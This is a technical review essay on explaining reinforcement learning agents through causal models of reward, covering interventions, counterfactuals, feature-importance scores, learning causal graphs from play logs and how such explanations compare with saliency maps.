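# Explaining reinforcement learning agents by causal effects on reward, and how readable such explanations are beside saliency maps

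## What it means to explain an agent by causes of its reward

Explainable reinforcement learning research tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. What it has learned is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read off the reason for a particular decision. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found that researchers do not agree on how to classify them. Some researchers explain an agent by causes. To work out how much reward the agent could expect if some feature of its situation were different, they use a set of equations that describe how variables affect one another.

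### An agent that waters a crop

A small farming problem from Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, can carry nearly all the vocabulary. Each day an agent decides how much to irrigate a crop. Before it decides, it receives three numbers: the humidity, the weight of the crop so far and the strength of the sunlight, or radiation. Together these numbers are the state, and each of them is a state feature. The amount of water is the action. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and in this toy case it fits on one line:

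irrigation = (radiation² − 0.4 × humidity) × (1.6 × crop weight + 0.2) / 0.6

The agent gives more water under strong sun and less in damp air. On a day with humidity 0.12, crop weight 0.44 and radiation 0.70, its rule sets the water at 0.67. Wang and colleagues deliberately made the rule slightly wrong, so it gives a light crop too little water and a heavy crop too much. An explanation has to fit the policy the agent actually has, including these errors.

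After each action the environment returns a number, the reward. The aim here is a heavy harvest, so let the reward for a day be the weight the crop puts on that day. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted. In the notation of Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, the return from day t is

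G(t) = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + γ² R(t+3) + …

where R is the reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 the return over a season is simply the weight at harvest minus the weight at the start. With γ = 0.9, a gain that arrives ten days later than the first one counts for about a third as much.

The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. For the day above, Q(state, 0.67) is the expected growth over the rest of the season if the agent gives 0.67 of water now and then follows its policy. The actual return can differ from the Q-value because it also depends on luck.

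### Equations with a direction

To ask about causes one needs a model of how the field works as well as the policy. Wang and colleagues supply two more equations, simplified a little here:

- humidity = 0.3 × yesterday's humidity + 0.7 × rain
- growth = 0.07 × (1 − (0.4 × humidity + 0.6 × irrigation − radiation²)²) + 0.03 × u

Rain and radiation each take a random value between 0 and 1. So does u, a noise term for unrecorded influences on growth, such as temperature. Growth is fastest when the total water from air and irrigation matches the sunlight.

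These equations and the policy form a structural causal model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines such a model by four parts: the variables inside the model, the background variables outside it, a function for each inside variable that gives its value from its direct causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the field example, arrows run from rain to humidity, from humidity to irrigation, and from both humidity and irrigation to growth.

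Unlike ordinary algebraic equations, these equations describe causation in one direction only. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) gives the example of a symptom y that depends on a disease x through y = βx + u. We can rearrange this into x = (y − u)/β, but treating the symptom will not cure the disease. The arrow from x to y shows the direction of causation, which the equals sign does not.

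Pearl also points out that the strong claims in a graph lie in its missing arrows. An arrow only allows for an influence, which may be weak, but a missing arrow asserts that there is no direct influence. The field example has no arrow from rain to growth, so it assumes that rain affects the crop only through humidity. Records of past days cannot establish such a claim on their own, because Pearl's rule is that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation alone cannot test. Wang and colleagues therefore take the graph as given and learn only the equations from data. Their graph also has an arrow from humidity to the crop weight that enters the policy, which the example omits so that a single day can be worked through by hand.

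### Seeing, setting and imagining

Suppose the humidity logged one day is 0.8. Yesterday's air can account for at most 0.3 of that, so it must have rained, and by the first equation the rain was at least 0.71. This inference is an example of conditioning, which means learning the value of one variable and revising expectations about the others, including its causes.

Now suppose that a misting machine holds the humidity at 0.8 whatever the weather. The humidity is then no evidence about rain, which still averages 0.5. This is an intervention, written do(humidity = 0.8). To compute its effects, we replace the equation for humidity with the constant 0.8 and leave every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as breaking the arrows that point into the variable. The intervention can therefore change the variable's effects but not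 its causes. In the entry's example, someone forces the flame of a gas grill to low while the gas is on high. The meat comes out rare, but the gas stays on high.

A treatment that looks better in observed data can do worse when it is assigned to everyone. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1, where patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. The doctors give treatment 0 to patients above 0.8 and treatment 1 to the rest. Patients recover under treatment 0 if they are younger than 0.4, and under treatment 1 if they are younger than, say, 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of those patients are too old, while 37.5 per cent recover on treatment 1. If every patient got treatment 0, 40 per cent would recover, compared with 30 per cent if every patient got treatment 1.

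The same thing happens with reward. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a hidden operating error affects both a stock manager's orders and the day's profit. On recorded days when the store is empty and the manager orders nothing, the average profit is 0.1. If an automated controller sets the order to nothing on such a day, the expected profit is 0.82. An agent that picks its actions from the recorded state alone avoids this problem, because no hidden error then affects its actions, but its state features can still be confounded. The weather sets the humidity, and humid days tend to follow other humid days, which also affected how much the crop grew and so how heavy it is now. A plain comparison of humid and dry days in the log mixes the effect of the current day's humidity with these earlier influences.

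What would have happened on one particular day is a counterfactual question, and neither conditioning nor intervention answers it. Suppose the crop gained 0.094 on the day described earlier, when humidity was 0.12 and irrigation was 0.67. We can calculate how much it would have gained had the humidity been 0.60 in three steps.

1. Recover the noise. Without its noise term, the growth equation gives 0.070 for that day. The other 0.024 was luck, which puts u at about 0.80.
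2. Change the variable. Replace the humidity equation with humidity = 0.60, and keep u, the radiation and the morning's crop weight as they were.
3. Recompute. The policy now gives 0.38 of water, and the growth comes to 0.070 plus the same 0.024 of luck, which is again 0.094.

An intervention on a new day with the same sunlight and crop weight would give a different figure. The new day's luck is unknown and averages 0.015, so the expected growth is 0.085. The counterfactual explains the original day because it keeps that day's luck. In Wang and colleagues' Blackjack experiment, the noise is the card the player happened to draw.

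Even a perfect experiment cannot answer every question of this kind. Pearl describes a drug trial in which equal shares of patients die with and without the drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may kill some patients and save just as many others. No patient can go through both arms of the trial, so only the equations can distinguish these possibilities, and the answer is only as reliable as the equations. The first step also requires noise that can be inferred from the record. Wang and colleagues ensure this by assuming that noise is additive in each equation. Where several noise values fit the same record, they propose averaging over them.

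### An effect on reward, or on something else

The quantity at the centre of a causal explanation by reward is a difference between two interventions:

E[return | do(feature = x′)] − E[return | do(feature = x)]

E stands for the expected value, an average over the noise. The formula is Pearl's standard measure of how well a treatment works, with a state feature as the treatment and the agent's return as the outcome. The result is in units of reward and always compares two stated values of the feature, so "the effect of humidity" means little without the two humidity levels being compared. The difference is a total effect if everything downstream may respond, including the agent's later actions, and a direct effect if the variables in between stay fixed.

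Papers on causes and reward do not all compute this quantity. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the state and the policy as the cause and the immediate reward as the effect. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looks for factors of the state that influence the chosen action and the reward components, the separately named parts that add up to the reward. Wang and colleagues score features by their effect on the action and, as a supplement, on the Q-value. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) follows the arrows from the action to the rewards it can lead to.

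These choices matter because they can lead to different answers. In the worked day above, raising the humidity from 0.12 to 0.60 cuts the irrigation from 0.67 to 0.38 but leaves the growth unchanged. Humidity is therefore important if judged by its effect on the action, but hardly matters if judged by its effect on that day's reward. Both judgements are correct, since the reward stays the same because the agent adjusts the water. Beechey and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign makes the car turn right, but the route to the left is equally long, so the sign changes the car's behaviour without affecting the distance travelled.

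A feature can also affect the reward without affecting the best action. Wang and colleagues give the example of pests, which reduce the harvest without changing how much water the crop should get. They also build a one-step problem with two state features, S₁ and S₂, and a reward of 100 × S₂ + a × S₁, where the action a lies between −1 and 1. The best policy depends only on the sign of S₁. But a small change in S₂ changes the Q-value a hundred times as much as the same change in S₁, so a score based on Q-values ranks S₂ first, even though S₂ plays no part in the decision.

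Scores based on the action also have a weakness. In Blackjack, one point more or less in the player's hand usually leaves the best move unchanged, so the hand scores zero at most steps even though the outcome of the game depends on it. Wang and colleagues recommend the action-based score by default, which is sensible for explaining why the agent took an action but wrong for explaining what its reward depends on.

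Q-values also need care because, as Beechey and colleagues point out, outcomes differ from predictions of outcomes. The road signs also show the distance to the destination. The car doesn't use that number, so hiding it would change neither the route nor the length of the trip. But the number would be very useful to an observer predicting how long the trip will be. A feature can therefore inform an estimate of the return without influencing the return through the agent's behaviour.

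### The heat map as the alternative

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's input image, brightest where the image most affects the agent's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made such maps for video-game agents by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the output changed. They coloured patches blue where they affected the choice of action and red where they affected the agent's estimate of future reward.

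Researchers have defended both saliency maps and causal explanations as suited to how people think. Greydanus and colleagues wanted explanations that an untrained eye could follow, and found that saliency maps were generally the most interpretable ones in earlier work on neural networks. Madumal and colleagues argue from cognitive science that people understand the world through cause and effect and explain events by what might have happened instead, which would make causal explanations the natural choice. A causal explanation is more informative because it gives the size of a stated change's effect on reward and shows how the change produces it. But its reader has to understand a graph, a hypothetical and a number, while the reader of a heat map only has to look at it. It remains unclear how much of the causal explanation can be kept in a form that is as easy to understand, and how much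 of what people infer from a heat map is true of the agent.

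## Writing the agent, its surroundings and its reward as equations

The graph and the numbers in a causal explanation both come from a set of equations. Wang and colleagues invented the crop field, so they knew its equations in advance. For most agents, researchers start with a list of what the agent observes and a log of its play that records the state, action, reward and next state at each step. They then choose the variables, decide which arrows to draw between them and fit an equation for each variable.

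### Choosing the variables

Raw observations usually contain too many variables to work with. StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players collect money, put up buildings and train soldiers, gives a program hundreds of them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) uses only six for a small StarCraft task called Build-Marine: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the money available and the game time. The agent only chooses what to build next, and simple rules handle details such as where a new barracks goes.

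*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) does something similar for MicroRTS, a simpler strategy game. The game's state is a grid of 16 × 16 cells with 27 numbers in each, or 6,912 in all. Experts on the game replaced these with counts, such as the number of enemy barracks. Programs can also search for meaningful variables automatically, but Zhang and colleagues point out that people still have to group and prune the results.

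Explanations can use only the variables in these equations, so a model containing only unit counts cannot explain an attack in terms of where the enemy's units are. Images are harder to model, and Wang and colleagues name them as a limit of their method because so many parts of an image interact.

### Four kinds of arrow

Wang and colleagues add causal arrows between features of the state at the same moment, so that an intervention on one feature produces a possible state. The standard formalism for reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has no such arrows. In it, the next state depends only on the current state and action. In one of their examples, a car has to stop before an obstacle, and its state includes the distance it has travelled and the distance left. Changing one without the other would describe a situation that cannot occur, so they draw an arrow from distance travelled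 to distance left. They choose the arrow's direction from their knowledge of driving. Logged data cannot be used to determine it, because the two distances always add up to the same total and each predicts the other perfectly.

The arrows from state features to the action represent the policy. Wang and colleagues draw one from every state feature and use the fitted equation to determine how much each feature matters.

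Arrows from one time step to the next represent the dynamics, meaning how the current state and action produce the next state. Their direction is easy to decide because causes come before effects.

**Into reward.** Somebody usually programmed the reward, so its equation is often known. Yu and colleagues let the user write it as a sum of components. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the components reward getting closer to the target, slowing down, straightening up and coming to rest. If part of the reward rule is unknown, they treat that part as one more variable to predict. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a rule for learning the arrows into the reward from data. A feature gets an arrow to the reward if the two remain statistically dependent when the action and all other features are held fixed. The paper proves that this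 rule finds the right arrows, assuming that the agent observes the whole state and that no arrows connect variables at the same moment. The proof therefore does not cover a graph like the one for the car.

### Fitting the equations and recovering the noise

Once the arrows are in place, fitting is ordinary supervised learning. For each variable, a program learns to predict its value from its direct causes, which are also called its parents. Wang and colleagues used linear regression for the car and neural networks for the crop and for Blackjack. They assume that every equation has the form

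V = f(parents) + U

where f is the fitted function and U is the noise. Because U = V − f(parents), exactly one noise value fits each record. In the crop example it was 0.094 − 0.070 = 0.024.

The answer depends on the form of the equation. Suppose some change would have halved the predicted growth from 0.070 to 0.035. If luck adds to growth, the crop would have gained 0.035 + 0.024 = 0.059. If luck multiplies growth, it would have gained half of the actual 0.094, which is 0.047. A long enough log could show which form is right, because multiplicative luck makes the scatter grow with the predicted growth. The form is worth checking because the subtraction gives a precise-looking number either way. The residual also includes any error in the fitted function, so a poor fit looks like luck. Wang and colleagues say their method doesn't require the additive form, and suggest a type of generative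 neural network as a replacement.

These equations cover a single step. To follow an effect over several days, Wang and colleagues chain copies of the model, feeding each day's output into the next. They assume the equations stay the same over time, so the equations need to be fitted only once. The chain can show how a change in today's humidity affects tomorrow's irrigation. It also carries errors forward, because each copy starts from the previous copy's predictions.

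### The action as a node or as a label

In Wang and colleagues' graph, the action is an ordinary variable with arrows going in and out. Madumal and colleagues instead label arrows with actions and call the result an action influence model. In their StarCraft model, the number of the agent's units depends on its supply depots and barracks only when the agent trains units. Each variable therefore has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The rewards are the nodes with no outgoing arrows.

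Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The state consists of the cleaner's position and whether each square is clean, and the cleaner can move left, move right or suck. If the action is a node, whether the left square will be clean depends on the action, the position and whether the square is clean now. If the action is a label, the position matters under "suck" but not under "left" or "right". The labelled version is easier to read because it shows only what matters for the chosen action.

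A labelled graph is easy to read, but it has no arrow into the action, so it cannot show how humidity changes the amount of irrigation. It also needs a finite list of actions, and fitting it directly means splitting the log into one part per action, which leaves little data for rare actions. Zhang and colleagues add an objection from strategy games, where each type of unit can do only a few things. An arrow from attacking units to the enemy base appears whenever those units attack the base, which a person could learn by watching the game.

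The action has to be a node if we want to measure how features affect it, or how they affect reward through it. Representing the action as a label suits an explanation that starts from a chosen action and follows its consequences.

### Learning the arrows from play

Wang and colleagues and Madumal and colleagues both start from a given graph. Wang and colleagues say it can come from background knowledge or from an algorithm that learns it from data. Madumal and colleagues have a person draw it, and argue that writing down the directions of causes by hand is much easier than learning a full model of the environment. That is reasonable for nine StarCraft variables, but less so for a system that nobody understands well, which is where an explanation would be most useful.

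Yu and colleagues learn the graph from the log. They test each current feature or action against each next-step variable, and draw an arrow between the two if they are still dependent when all the other current variables are held fixed. To test humidity against growth, for example, one would take days with equal radiation, crop weight and irrigation and check whether growth differed on the humid ones. Exact matches are rare, so they use a statistical test that does not need them.

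Holding the other variables fixed matters because the agent's behaviour creates correlations. If the agent waters according to humidity, humidity correlates with everything that water affects. Choosing actions at random would not remove all such correlations, because earlier steps have already linked the current features to one another.

Yu and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, their test finds exactly the right parents whatever policy produced the log. The first is that the next-step variables do not influence one another within the same step. The second is that the data are "faithful" to the graph, meaning that two variables look independent only when the graph implies it, not by coincidence.

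Faithfulness may not hold when the log comes from a trained agent. The crop agent computes irrigation exactly from humidity, crop weight and radiation, so once any three of these four quantities are fixed, the fourth cannot vary. A perfect test on that log would find no arrow into growth, even though water and sunlight affect it. The remedy is to make the agent deviate from its policy now and then. Yu and colleagues added noise to the policy when they collected 150,000 samples from the lander. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) similarly reports that stronger disturbances to the system brought the recovered graph closer to the true physics.

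### From one graph to a graph for each action

After finding the arrows, Yu and colleagues fit a neural network for each next-step variable, using only its parents as inputs. The network gives each parent feature a weight:

weight of feature i = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · q))

Here kᵢ is a learned vector for feature i, q is a vector computed from the action, and the sum runs over all the parent features. The action gets the remaining weight. This is a form of attention, a standard technique for weighting a network's inputs. The network sums the weighted contributions and converts the result into a probability distribution for the variable's next value.

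The weights depend on the action but not on the values of the features. For any given action, Yu and colleagues can therefore drop the arrows with small weights and obtain an action influence model without splitting the log. The method also works for continuous actions such as an engine's throttle. However, an equation that outputs a distribution has no separate noise term to recover. To estimate what another action would have led to, Yu and colleagues simulate the most likely course of play after it. Under the definitions used here, this is an intervention because it does not hold fixed the chance events of the original case.

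To measure accuracy, they built a small artificial environment with four actions, five state variables and known causal arrows. They designed it to mislead, for example by including two variables that rise over time and correlate strongly, though neither affects the other.

| Method | Accuracy in recovering the known dependencies |
|---|---|
| Test for arrows, then attention weights | 99.3% |
| Separate test for arrows under each action | 97.0% |
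| Attention weights alone, with every arrow allowed | 90.0% |

Across the four actions, there are 100 possible arrows from a current state variable to a next-step one, and only 26 are real according to the environment's equations. If accuracy means the share of these 100 that a method judges correctly, drawing no arrows would score 74%, which makes 90.0% less impressive. The gap between 90.0% and 99.3% is therefore large, and it shows that attention weights alone are a poor guide to causes. The 2.3-point lead over separate tests is weaker evidence because it comes from a single environment that the researchers designed.

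Build-Marine shows how such errors affect an explanation. With every arrow allowed, the network gave game time a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of supply depots after the agent builds some. An explanation based on that weight would be that there are four depots because the clock shows 140. The correlation is real, since the agent keeps building depots as the game goes on, but the independence test removed the arrow from game time to depots.

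The test also failed to find some arrows that should exist. In Build-Marine it found none from workers to money, although workers collect the money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to exploration: the agent had rarely tried building more workers, so the log contained too little evidence. In Lunar Lander the test found no causes for "rest", the variable that records whether the craft has come to rest. Yu and colleagues again attribute this to a lack of opportunities in the log, but they also conclude that resting is not an important consideration in the agent's policy. That conclusion does not follow from an uninformative log, because an agent could value something that its log rarely records. A reader who sees no arrow cannot tell whether the influence is absent or the log had too little data to reveal it.

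Zhang and colleagues avoid independence tests because they are slow. They fit a model made of many small decision trees to predict the change in one variable from all the others. For each moment in the log, they compare the prediction when a suspected cause is at its average with the prediction when it is one standard deviation higher. If at least 97.5% of these differences have the same sign, they draw an arrow from the suspected cause to the variable. On PongDuel, a two-player game with 12 variables, this took 0.5 seconds, compared with 23.2 and 8.7 seconds for two established methods that use independence tests. This strict rule misses a cause that raises the variable in some situations and lowers it in others, so they suggest a variant that first sorts the moments into groups.

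### The price of a readable graph

A graph with fewer arrows is easier to read. Yu and colleagues control the number of arrows with a threshold, η, for the independence test. Their main text contradicts itself about the direction. One sentence says that a smaller threshold gives a sparser graph, and another, describing their theorem, says that lowering the threshold makes the graph denser and the predictions better. The theorem itself, in an appendix, agrees with the first sentence. If η₁ ≤ η₂, every parent found with η₁ is also found with η₂, and

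E[ D(true ‖ fitted with η₁) ] ≥ E[ D(true ‖ fitted with η₂) ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one. A smaller threshold therefore means fewer arrows and predictions that are no better, and usually worse. The reason is simple: a perfectly fitted equation can ignore a useless input, but it cannot make up for a missing one.

"Perfectly fitted" is a strong condition. With limited data, useless inputs do harm, as the link between game time and supply depots showed. In practice, agents trained with the help of Yu and colleagues' sparse model learned about as well as those trained with models that allowed every arrow. But the researchers sometimes used different graphs for training and explaining. For the version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, they set η to 0.4 when training an agent and to 0.05, a much stricter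 standard, when explaining one that was already trained.

### Where the equations fail

**Hidden common causes.** If something outside the model affects two variables, they correlate even though neither affects the other, and a test may draw a false arrow between them. The same problem distorts the estimated effects of actions. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a difference between two averages over a hidden variable u:

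- E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)
- E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

Only the last factor differs. In the clinic described earlier, u would be the patient's age if the records had left it out.

Researchers can sometimes add a hidden cause to the model. Zhang and colleagues include the elapsed game time because many unrelated things happen at the same stage of a game. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues built a 12-step game in which a hidden switch, fixed at the start, decides which choice is best. An agent that learned to infer the switch from the history of play succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% for one that did not. This works when the hidden variable affects the logged data. Otherwise researchers have to assume that there is no hidden cause. Zhang and colleagues assume this because, they argue, their variables include everything relevant. That is hard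 to accept when the variables are unit counts, because the positions of units surely affect which of them survive.

If a lander always comes down upright, the log has no record of what its engines do when it is upside down, but the fitted equations will still return a number for that case. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues show how badly learned patterns can fail in new conditions, though they tested a policy rather than an explanation. They trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart and gave it eight extra inputs that revealed the right action during training. When those inputs were replaced with noise, its average return fell from 416 to 15. An agent given only the four physical features scored 500 in both conditions, but the researchers could design it only because they already knew which inputs to leave out. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting a confidence level with each score, so that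 users can spot cases unlike anything in the log.

Errors in the graph carry into every later calculation. Without the arrow from distance travelled to distance left, for example, the distance travelled would seem to have no effect on when the car brakes. A good fit to the data does not rule out such errors, since a graph with an arrow drawn backwards can fit just as well.

### Counterfactuals that no experiment can settle

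The problem in Pearl's drug trial also arises for agents, even when every probability is known. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show this with an action that can lead to four outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

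The agent took the first action and got outcome 2. What would the alternative have led to?

Suppose the environment draws a random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Outcome 2 then means that the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, outcome 2 takes up the range from 0 to 0.25 and outcome 3 the range from 0.25 to 0.5, so the outcome would have been 3. Now suppose the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. The number was still between 0.25 and 0.5, but under the alternative action it would have produced outcome 4. Both orders give the probabilities in the table, so no number of trials of each action could tell them apart, yet they give different answers about what would have happened in this case.

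Oberst and Sontag find outcome 3 a strange answer, because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. To exclude such answers, they propose a condition called counterfactual stability, which requires the outcome to stay as observed unless the change makes some other outcome more likely relative to the observed one. Outcome 4 meets this condition, since its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.50. Their Gumbel-max model satisfies the condition. It adds a random number from the bell-like Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest total. The model gives definite answers, but Oberst and Sontag say that these rest on an assumption that data cannot test. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that this difficulty affects counterfactuals about categories in general,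 not only the Gumbel-max model.

A later reply, *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025), calculates the full range of counterfactual probabilities that the transition probabilities allow. In its three-state example, the agent moved from state 0 to state 1, although it could also have stayed in state 0 or gone to state 2. The question is where it would have gone if it had started in state 1, from which it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Across all the causal models that fit, the counterfactual probability of either move can be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 for state 0 and 0.65 for state 2.

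Lally and colleagues object to the 0.65. The agent could have reached state 2 on the real occasion and did not, so they see no reason for state 2 to become more likely than its usual 0.6. They add the condition that an outcome that was possible but did not happen cannot become more likely in the counterfactual. This also applies to state 0, so neither probability can rise. Since the two must add up to 1, they have to be exactly 0.4 for state 0 and 0.6 for state 2. The argument is sensible, but the exact answer again depends on an assumption. Without it, the data are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

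In practice, the probabilities are estimates. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval estimated from data and derives bounds that hold for every set of probabilities inside the intervals and every causal model compatible with them, subject to the same two conditions. In the paper's example of a patient with sepsis, the best estimate may suggest that a different dose at one step would have prevented a bad outcome, while other models that fit the data equally well suggest that the outcome would have been bad anyway. The method looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have reached a chosen return in all of these models.

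This problem affects explanations of a particular episode, which are often what people want, but not estimates of average effects. The difference in expected return between two interventions depends only on probabilities that experiments can measure. Additive noise avoids the problem for continuous quantities such as crop weight, but only by assuming how chance enters each equation.

### How researchers check their models

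Most checks of these equations measure how well they predict. Madumal and colleagues tested whether their equations could predict the agent's next action. They used each equation to calculate how much its variable would change, then picked the action associated with the largest change. With the best of three fitting methods, accuracy ranged from 94.7% in StarCraft, with four actions, to 56.9% for a two-legged walking robot, whose continuous actions the model cannot handle properly.

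An equation can predict well without being causal. Zhang and colleagues compared their causal model with an ordinary decision tree that had no causal graph. The causal model predicted the agent's actions better in three environments, by 86.0% to 80.3% in a small version of MicroRTS. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the decision tree did better, by 94.1% to 91.4%. Since a model with no causal structure can predict better, better prediction is not evidence that a graph's arrows are right. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour, not as a record of its internal reasoning. They did check one intervention in MicroRTS by simulation. Their graph implied that building more heavy units would reduce the enemy's heavy units, and in the simulated game one of the new units did destroy an enemy one, though this is a single anecdote.

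Da Costa Cunha and colleagues ran the weakest test, on CartPole and Lunar Lander. They trained a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and scored each feature by how strongly the prediction responded to a small change in it. They call the network a structural causal model, but it has no graph, so every input can affect every output. The same set-up made Yu and colleagues' attention weights misleading. The scores also measure effects on the next state, so they don't show which features drive the agent's choices or its reward.

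The only comparison was with random scores. Across similar states, the network's scores varied 82% less than the random ones, averaged over the two tasks. Scores that never changed would vary 100% less, even if they were all wrong. The predicted states correlated at 0.997 with the real ones, but a pole moves so little in one time step that predicting no change would probably come close. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues conclude that causal explanations are more trustworthy than correlational ones, but they tested no correlational method, such as a saliency map.

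Yu and colleagues' artificial environment is a better test because its true causal arrows are known. Interventions would be better still, and they are easy to run for agents in simulators. Researchers can set a feature to a new value, run the simulation and compare the result with the equations' predictions. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues recommend checking models against interventions kept out of the training data, but they report no such check for their own explanations.

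## Scoring each state feature by its effect on expected reward

We can use the equations to calculate how much the agent's action or expected return would change if we changed one state feature and let the other variables respond. Repeating this for every feature gives each one a score for that moment. The scores depend heavily on which other variables we allow to change in response.

### One change with four answers

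Suppose an agent controls a car's brakes. It observes the speed V, the distance B that the car would need to stop, and the gap G to the car in front. It then chooses how hard to brake, A, and receives a reward R:

- B = 0.5V + 1
- A = 0.3B − 0.1G + 0.1V
- R = V − 1.5B − 2A

The reward favours speed and penalises long stopping distances and hard braking. With V = 10 and G = 8, the stopping distance is 6, the braking is 2 and the reward is 10 − 9 − 4 = −3. Raising V to 11 changes the reward by an amount that depends on what else may change:

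| What may respond to the higher speed | B | A | R | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 | −2 | +1 |
| Braking only | 6 | 2.1 | −2.2 | +0.8 |
| Stopping distance only | 6.5 | 2 | −2.75 | +0.25 |
| Stopping distance and braking | 6.5 | 2.25 | −3.25 | −0.25 |

The +1 is the direct effect, which is how much the reward rule adds for one more unit of speed on its own. The +0.8 would apply to a faster car with better brakes, whose stopping distance stayed at 6 while the agent adjusted its braking. The +0.25 applies if the car speeds up but the agent doesn't react, perhaps because the brake pedal is stuck. The −0.25 is the total effect, which is the change in reward if this car, with this agent, goes faster. Most people asking about the effect of speed would have this last value in mind.

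The total effect of speed on reward is −0.25, the sum of four paths. Speed directly raises reward by 1. It lowers reward by 0.75 through the longer stopping distance, and by 0.2 because the agent brakes harder at higher speeds. It lowers reward by another 0.3 because the longer stopping distance also makes the agent brake harder. This last path operates only when stopping distance and braking are both allowed to change. Without it, the sum would be +0.05.

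Suppose a researcher leaves the arrow from V to B out of the graph. An intervention on V then leaves B at 6, and the model gives a total effect of +0.8 instead of −0.25. The explanation would be that going faster raises the reward, when it actually lowers it. The equations for braking and reward would still fit the log perfectly, so checking their fit would not reveal the mistake.

### Two scores from the same intervention

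Wang and colleagues turn this kind of calculation into two scores. Both start from a recorded state s and action a, and ask what would have happened at that moment if feature i had been higher by a small step δ:

- action score = | A′ − a | / δ
- Q-value score = | Q(s′, A′) − Q(s, a) | / δ

Here s′ is the state after the other features have responded to the change, and A′ is the action the agent would have taken in that state. The calculation is counterfactual, so it keeps the noise values of the recorded moment. Wang and colleagues repeat it with a downward step and average the two results. If a feature has only two values, they switch it to the other value.

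In the braking example, the action score of speed is 2.25 − 2 = 0.25. If the episode ends after one step, the Q-value is the reward, and the Q-value score is also 0.25, which is the total effect without its minus sign. Because both scores take absolute values, a reader learns that speed matters but not whether more speed would help or hurt. The missing arrow from V to B would change the score from 0.25 to 0.8 without showing that the effect had also changed direction. The calculation already produces the signed difference, so reporting it would take no extra computation.

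Averaging the effects of the upward and downward steps can also give the same score to two cases that call for different advice. In one, the present speed is the best possible, so a step in either direction lowers the return. In the other, more speed is always better, so a step up raises the return and a step down lowers it.

The Q-value score is necessary because many agents choose from a short list of actions, so a small change in a feature usually leaves the choice unchanged and the action score at zero. The action score is also zero when no causal path leads from the feature to the action, and a reader cannot tell these cases apart. The Q-value can change even when the action does not. Its score is also closer to an effect on expected reward, although the Q-function is often the agent's own learned estimate, and errors in that estimate affect the score.

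Both scores hold the policy fixed, so they describe how features affect this agent's choices, not what it would have learned in a different world. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) makes the same distinction for its causal model of how an agent selects actions.

### Results on four problems

For the day worked through earlier, Wang and colleagues' method scores rain even though the irrigation policy never receives it as an input. In the published equations, one unit of rain raises humidity by 0.7, and one unit of humidity lowers irrigation by about 0.60, so one unit of rain lowers irrigation by about 0.42. Perturbing the policy's inputs one at a time could not reveal this effect.

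Wang and colleagues also report a higher score for humidity than the one-at-a-time method gives. They attribute the difference to a second path, in which humidity affects the crop's weight and the weight affects the irrigation. But by their own equations, this path changes the score by at most about 0.05 on this day, less than a tenth of the direct effect.

In the collision avoidance problem, a car starts from rest and has to stop at an obstacle as quickly as possible. The best policy is to accelerate fully until the distance left falls to the distance needed to stop from top speed, and then brake fully. The inequality in the paper's printed rule is reversed, so the car would brake when far away and accelerate when close. The paper's verbal description and results both fit the rule given here.

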